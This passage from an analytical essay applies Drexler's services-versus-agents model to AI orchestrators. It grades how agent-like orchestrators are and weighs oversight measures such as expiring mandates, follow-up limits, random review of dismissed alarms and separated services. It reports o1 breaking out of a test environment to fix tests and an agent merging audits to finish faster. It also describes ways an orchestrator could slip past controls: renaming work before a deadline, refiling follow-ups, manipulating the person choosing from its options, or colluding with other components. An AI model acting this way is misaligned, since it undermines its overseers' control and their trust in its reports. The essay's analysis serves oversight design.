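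Drexler's model depends on this separation. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, according to which how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. If that is right, a system of any intelligence can have a goal that is limited in scope and time.

The thesis is that the two can occur separately, not that they usually will. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is good evidence that capable models find unexpected ways to finish an assigned task, but weaker evidence that they acquire aims that outlast it. Resourcefulness would matter more in an orchestrator, though,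 because some of its tasks have no end.

An orchestrator can also gain authority by giving good advice. *Tools want to become agents* describes a system that only makes plans, and must find the best plan for using its owner's resources. The system is itself one of those resources and may be the most effective, so the best plan may be to give it a larger role. If an engineer asks the shop's orchestrator how to halve repair times, a truthful answer might be that it should stop waiting for her approval. The orchestrator can give this answer without wanting power, and she may be right to follow it.

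Aims can also grow more slowly, through selection. Suppose a software vendor tries many versions of an orchestrator, half of which rarely start new work and half of which often do. Customers find the busy ones more impressive, so at each review the vendor keeps 80 percent of the busy versions and 60 percent of the quiet ones. After five reviews, the ratio of busy to quiet versions is (0.8/0.6)⁵, or about 4.2 to 1, and the busy ones make up 81 percent of those left, even though nobody gave an instruction to favor orchestrators that create work. Drexler calls such tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light, and distinguishes them from anything like a will. The distinction may not make much practical difference to a company whose orchestrator keeps finding more to do.

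### Grading orchestrators

Drexler concedes that there is no clear line between services and agents, so it is more useful to ask how agent-like a system has become in several respects. Five seem to matter most, and each can be graded from 0 to 2.

| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives that span tasks | Handles each task separately | Serves one objective through several tasks | Trades different objectives off against each other |
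| Persistent aims | Keeps none of its own | Keeps an aim until one job is finished | Keeps aims across jobs, with no fixed end |
| Planning range | The next action | The end of the current job | Beyond the current job |
| Self-chosen problems | Takes problems as they arrive | Writes its own subtasks for a given goal | Takes on problems that nobody reported |
| Authority to act | Only recommends | Starts listed jobs, or a limited number of its own | Starts jobs that nobody listed, for as long as it runs |

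The next table applies these grades to four kinds of system, based on what their developers have published. The rule-based scheduler is Symphony's dispatcher, and the triage agent is the one Amazon's Kiro team uses. The Conductor and E3-Orch represent trained orchestrators, and Cursor's project coordinator represents persistent ones.

| Criterion | Rule-based scheduler | Incident-triage agent | Trained orchestrator | Persistent project orchestrator |
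|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives that span tasks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Persistent aims | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Planning range | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Self-chosen problems | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Authority to act | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The grades depend on an agent's job, not its intelligence, so a more capable model in the same position would get the same grades. The triage agent can diagnose failures that Symphony's dispatcher could not, but it scores no higher overall because it handles one incident at a time and leaves the response to an engineer. By contrast, LaunchDarkly's triage agent writes repair plans and opens tickets that set two other agents to work, so it would get a 1 for self-chosen problems and another for authority.

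The dispatcher scores 0 for persistent aims, although it runs indefinitely, because it isn't built to pursue any particular outcome for a ticket. When somebody closes a ticket, the dispatcher stops the worker and continues with the other tickets.

Trained orchestrators get a 1 on every line, so they are something like short-lived agents. Each has an objective, plans how to reach it, writes tasks and starts workers, but all of this ends when it returns the answer. Ngo's worry about overseers with very long training episodes doesn't yet apply to them, but it would if developers rewarded an orchestrator for a business's performance over a month.

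The project coordinator comes closest to a unified agent, though some of its grades are debatable. An engineer told it what kind of design mistake to look for, so one could argue that it only partly chooses its own problems. It gets a 1 for objectives because it manages only one project. A company could raise that grade by putting the same coordinator in charge of its whole online shop and letting it weigh lost sales against slow pages and excluded customers. The coordinator would then have a 2 on every line without any advance in AI.

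Drexler could still object that the coordinator's objectives belong to the shop's owners, whereas a unified agent would have its own. But who first stated an aim seems to matter less than whether the coordinator drops it once the reason for it is gone. Suppose the coordinator has a standing aim to improve a product's page, and the owners decide to withdraw the product. If the coordinator drops the aim when it learns of the decision, it is still serving the owners. If it keeps opening tasks until somebody finds and deletes the old instruction, the aim has in practice become its own.

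The grades describe only the orchestrator. Agents can also act jointly without a central coordinator, so keeping the orchestrator simple is not enough to make a system safe.

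## Keeping judgment out of the dispatcher, and what it costs

A company can make its orchestrator less agent-like, without weakening any of its models, by taking decisions away from it. The obvious alternative is to have people make those decisions. Drexler sees little incentive for companies to hand strategic decisions to AI.

### Choosing from a menu

Drexler observes that an AI system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A strategy developed slowly can still include fast responses. US nuclear strategy, for example, developed over decades but allows for an immediate counterstrike. In an emergency, a leader could choose quickly from a short menu of options. Drexler therefore thinks that giving up control of increasingly high-level decisions would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

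A menu doesn't leave people in charge if the system manipulates the person reading it. Drexler proposes changing what developers reward. Suppose a repair would save the shop $100. If developers reward actual savings, an honest description that the engineer accepts 40 percent of the time has an expected reward of 40, while one that hides the risks and is accepted 90 percent of the time has an expected reward of 90. If developers instead reward the savings the repair would produce *if she accepted it*, both descriptions earn 100 and the system gains nothing by misleading her.

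Drexler also wants the options to differ in their costs, benefits and risks, without a single score that combines them. The system can drop an option that is worse than another in every respect. It doesn't need to weigh lost sales against excluded customers, because the person does that when she chooses.

He concedes that competition could undermine this, since the most popular advisers may be the ones whose advice is most appealing. A vendor is advertising p when it boasts that engineers accept 95 percent of its orchestrator's proposals.

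### Small choices that add up to a strategy

Triage doesn't fit neatly into Drexler's division between tactics and strategy. Dismissing one alarm is a small, quick and therefore tactical decision. But if the orchestrator dismisses nearly every complaint about screen readers for a year, the shop has in effect decided not to serve blind customers. Nobody was given that choice, because no single dismissal was important enough to put on a menu of options.

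Having a person make each decision would take a lot of staff time. The fixed rule described earlier flagged 117 alarms a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 19.5 hours a day, or about two and a half engineers working full time. Reviewing all 1,000 alarms would take 167 hours. An engineer who spent 30 seconds on each of the 117 could finish in an hour, but she would mostly be trusting the orchestrator's summaries.

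Drexler writes that human oversight adds value in engineering design because finding out what people want is part of the job. This is more true of a client discussing a new factory than of an engineer reading 98 false alarms.

Another of Drexler's distinctions is more useful here, although he applies it to basic AI research and explicitly leaves applications aside. He separates *participation*, where people act inside a process and may slow it down, from *guidance*, where they set objectives and assess results, and *monitoring*, where they watch for trouble and intervene. The shop's owners can't participate in a thousand decisions a day, but they can guide and monitor them. There seem to be few published trials of measures that would help them do this, so the shop calculations are only illustrations.

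### Separate services with no shared memory

The shop could run triage, ranking and dispatch as three services. Triage receives one alarm and the tables it needs, and returns a label. Ranking receives the accepted problems and returns them in order. The dispatcher starts workers on the problems, beginning at the top of the list. No single service has all three of an overview of the business, a memory of its history and the authority to start work, so long-term aims can't easily build up in any of them.

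The drawback is that the services miss patterns. None of them would connect the payment program's crashes at two, ten and six. The essay *decomposing agency capabilities without desires* considers this kind of split, in which an agent is divided into separable parts. It says arbitrary combinations of parts would probably work less well than parts adapted to each other, and suggests that bureaucracies are evidence of this, but says it is hard to tell how much worse they would be.

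The separation can also disappear gradually. Suppose the ranking service keeps misranking a certain kind of fault, so an engineer adds a comment box to the triage label. The triage model writes "similar to last Tuesday" in it. To interpret that comment, the ranking service needs access to last Tuesday's tickets, so the issue tracker becomes a shared memory.

A fixed list of permitted labels would prevent this if software rejected any other label. Written instructions may not be enough. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) found that agents in a software-translation project mostly followed written guidance about orchestration, but cost more than agents in a system that enforced the rules. The two systems apparently differed in other ways too, so enforcement may not explain all of the difference in cost.

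### Weights and definitions that people control

If people write the table of weights and the orchestrator can't edit it, the orchestrator doesn't need its own view of how bad lost sales are compared with slow pages. But the definitions matter as much as the weights. Suppose the table gives failing payments a weight of 12 and slow pages a weight of 5. A payment page that takes 40 seconds to accept a card could fit either row, so whatever picks the row also decides the rank. The owners could settle this in advance by defining any payment slower than 20 seconds as failing.

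Precise instructions can improve results without making an agent more expensive to run. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gave an agent the same 12 tasks with brief, vague instructions and with instructions that specified formats and file paths. With the specific instructions, the agent passed more checkpoints at a similar cost, although it did no better on several tasks. However, someone has to write specific instructions, and they can only cover problems that people have foreseen.

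Alarms that the table doesn't cover must go to a person. If there are 30 a day and each takes ten minutes, that is five hours of work. The company will be tempted to let the orchestrator draft new rows for the table and have an engineer approve them. Most of the drafts will probably be sensible, so she will read them less and less carefully. After a year, the table may contain mainly the model's judgments, while everyone still thinks of it as the owners' policy.

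### Mandates that expire

A standing instruction, such as "keep improving the product page", can have a named owner and an end date. From that date, the dispatcher refuses further tasks under the instruction unless the owner renews it. This helps end work that no longer has a purpose, such as improving a page for a product the shop no longer sells.

If an instruction becomes pointless at a random moment in its term, it will continue for half the term on average. Suppose the shop has 60 standing instructions. With 30-day terms, the owners must consider two renewals a day, and a pointless instruction lasts an average of 15 more days. With 90-day terms, they must consider only two renewals every three days, but a pointless instruction lasts an average of 45 more days.

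An instruction can also expire while the shop still needs it. If the instruction to watch for expiring security certificates lapses over a holiday, customers may be unable to pay in January. One compromise is to give long terms to instructions that only let the orchestrator watch, and short terms to those that let it start work.

This measure fails if renewal is automatic. Less obviously, it can also fail if the owner renews based on a progress report that the orchestrator wrote. The orchestrator could also open a new task just before the deadline and continue the same work under another name, unless new tasks inherit the end date of the instruction that led to them.

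### Limits on follow-up tasks

A limit on follow-ups should likewise apply to the whole chain. Suppose the shop allows three generations of follow-ups after the original task. If each task leads to 1.5 more on average, the expected total is

1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + 1.5³ ≈ 8.1

instead of having no limit. If each task leads to only 0.8 more, the chain would have ended by itself after five tasks on average. The limit reduces this to about three, so the shop loses two useful or useless tasks out of five. One of them might have been the repair of the memory leak.

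A person can grant exceptions to the limit, but an orchestrator may also get around it by accident. It can file a follow-up as a new problem, which gets a fresh allowance, or combine several jobs into one large task. A limit on total spending is harder to avoid this way if new problems draw on the same budget.

### Human review of dismissed alarms

None of these limits reveals a real problem that triage has dismissed, but the random sample of 50 dismissals a day, described earlier, can, provided that ordinary code selects it. Reading the sample would take an engineer more than eight hours a day at ten minutes per dismissal.

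In a month, she would expect to find about six real problems if the shop used the careless judge from the earlier example, and one or two if it used the careful one. That would usually be enough to tell which kind of judge the shop has. But the careless judge drops about 120 real problems a month, so the sample recovers only 5 percent of them and is mainly useful for measuring the judge.

The engineer would find nothing on most days, so a manager could easily conclude that the review was a waste of time and cut the sample to ten. The review would then catch, on average, about one real problem a month from the careless judge, which is too few to distinguish that judge reliably from the careful one.

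The company might instead ask the model to select its most doubtful dismissals for review. This is worth adding to the random sample but can't replace it, because it leaves out mistakes the model made with confidence. If the model confidently dismisses screen-reader complaints as trivial, it may never select them.

### Who reconciles the services?

Separate services will sometimes contradict each other. Triage may mark a fault as urgent while ranking puts it near the bottom, or one service may treat two reports as a single fault while another counts them twice. The company then needs a component to reconcile these outputs. If that component has to understand both services' reasons, it needs much of the overview that the company tried to remove. The company could split this component too, but its parts would then need their own coordinator.

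One way to keep judgment out of the dispatcher is to have a person decide. In his 2023 essay *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler assigns proposing, evaluating and acting to different AI systems. Several generative models produce competing plans on request, independent critics compare them, and people choose one. Task-focused agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps. The process routinely discards most proposals, and a model that proposes plans on request has no particular reason to defend any one of them.

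The arrangement suits slow, complicated projects, such as Drexler's examples of building a factory, deploying a communication system and developing a drug. He accepts that a single agent may be efficient and harmless for a narrow task with fast decisions, such as driving. The shop's decisions at night must be fast but draw on several departments, so neither case fits it very well.

Some readers of the essay objected that the arrangement would be too slow or expensive for many uses. One commenter who supported it guessed that the extra checks would multiply the hardware needed to run the models by 10 to 20. Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, measured much smaller arrangements. They tested five open models on programming, chess and mathematics, and compared single answers with three alternatives:

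- a model that criticized and revised its own answer
- a selector that chose among three answers
- a debate between two copies, with a judge

Averaged over the models, the largest gain on any subject was 4.6 percentage points, and the extra calls used about two to four times as many tokens as a single answer. Harder problems did not benefit noticeably more, but the choice of model mattered a lot. A company would therefore have to test whether critics help with its own model, and couldn't assume they are worth the money for its hardest cases.

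For the shop, there are three candidates for the job of reconciling the services:

| Reconciler | Main advantage | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | Fast and predictable | Handles unforeseen conflicts badly | Engineers keep adding exceptions |
| A person | Can judge what the owners want | Time, especially at night | She approves recommendations by habit |
| Another model | Can read both sides quickly | Tokens and unpredictable mistakes | It gains memory and authority, and becomes the orchestrator |

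With fixed code, no higher-level component has to make the decision, but even a simple rule can have side effects. The models in the vulnerability test tended to exaggerate urgency, so a cautious-sounding rule such as "take the more urgent label" could put half the queue at the top.

If one in ten of the 117 flagged alarms produced a conflict, a person would have about 12 to settle each day. That is two hours' work, which a company could staff in the daytime. At night, another model could settle conflicts under strict limits. It might receive one conflict at a time, choose only between the answers already submitted, and keep no record afterwards. These limits would prevent it from starting a project of its own, but it could still choose badly.

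Critics and reconcilers might also fail together. Drexler argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that adversarial roles, diverse training and restricted communication make collusion between components difficult. These measures work better against deliberate cooperation than against mistakes that copies of one model share.

### Comparisons of fixed and model-led workflows

*How to deal with AI Agents that Phone It In*, published by the web consultancy Tag1 in December 2025, describes a model that did badly as a planner. Scott Hadfield, an engineer at Tag1, wanted security audits of 25 software modules. A discovery agent running on Claude Sonnet had to find the modules and start an audit agent on each.

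The first few audits were solid, but the model then began to take shortcuts and guess what modules did. After 18 audits, it said it would combine the six it thought were left into one, and the result was poor. Auditing a single module by itself had given much better reports.

Hadfield calls this "planner fatigue". He thinks the model was balancing completing the list against doing thorough audits, and sacrificed depth to get to the end. He also raises the possibility that text from earlier audits may have affected later ones. He replaced the discovery agent with a short script that loops through the modules and starts a separate audit for each. This removes both possible causes, so it doesn't show which was responsible. The example is one vendor's experience, but it illustrates how a model can merge bounded tasks that people meant to keep apart.

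*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that looping, branching and stopping belong in ordinary code, because they must happen exactly as specified and a model's sampled output can't guarantee that. This is convincing for a list of 25 modules, but less so when nobody knows the next step in advance. Tag1 itself recommends letting a model direct research and the analysis of unfamiliar programs.

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It compares two versions of a system that translated test programs into Python from COBOL, an old programming language that many banks and governments still use. Both versions used the same models, instructions and tools. Code determined the order of steps, the retries and the stopping point in the fixed version, while the model decided these in the other.

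The table shows two of their measures. "Success" is the share of runs that produced a working program and passed every test. "Weak runs" is the 5th percentile of accuracy over repeated runs, which indicates how accurate the system was in its worst runs.

| Model | Success, fixed | Success, model-led | Weak runs, fixed | Weak runs, model-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2% | 91.8% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
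| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 91.0% | 93.7% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 87.2% | 90.6% | 95.1% | 94.1% |

Lwin and Kumar emphasize that the fixed version was more robust, but its advantage in weak runs was at most one percentage point. The model-led version led by 1.6 to 3.4 points on complete success, which may matter more to a company that needs a program to pass every test. Both versions also passed slightly more tests in total than the original COBOL programs did, which is odd for faithful translations, so small differences in accuracy deserve little weight.

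The difference in token use is much larger. On complex groups of programs, the model-led version often used 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, compared with about 400,000 to 700,000 for the fixed version. Lwin and Kumar acknowledge that translation suits a fixed workflow because its stages are clear and tests can check the results. They expect the fixed version's advantage to shrink where checks are weak or the task is open-ended.

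Other comparisons are less one-sided:

- *Beyond Rule-Based Workflows* (2026) found that a model-led system and a fixed workflow both scored 64.2 percent when every agent used the same model. In another comparison, the model-led system did better, partly because its orchestrator could adjust instructions without repeating finished work. It used slightly more tokens on simpler tasks.
- *AgentODRL* (2025) used a model to choose how much processing each case needed when generating machine-readable usage policies. This took 46.2 million tokens, compared with 47.9 and 49.5 million when every case followed one of two longer fixed paths.
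- *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) compared planning the work as a graph before execution with ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. Neither was consistently better across business departments.

More elaborate coordination can be expensive even when the model stays the same. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, a simple loop achieved the same result as a multi-agent workflow at about 40 percent of the cost, and took about as long per file. Both runs used Claude Code with Claude Opus 5. Two runs are too few to show how much the costs would vary.

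A company can also use a model to work out a procedure and then turn it into code. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) proposes extracting fixed workflows from records of agents' successful work. According to the paper, an agent-led workflow uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, a hybrid in which a model only interprets or classifies at certain stages uses 1,000 to 5,000, and a fully fixed workflow uses none.

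Suppose the shop has 100 incidents and an agent uses 30,000 tokens on each, or 3 million in total. If code can handle 70 of them, hybrids can handle another 20 at 3,000 tokens each, and the last 10 still go to an agent, the total falls to 360,000. This reverses capability creep for familiar problems, because people remove judgment from the running system once they know what to do. But the code keeps applying whatever worked when it was written. If the shop changes its payment provider, a hard-coded repair might restart the wrong service every night until someone notices.
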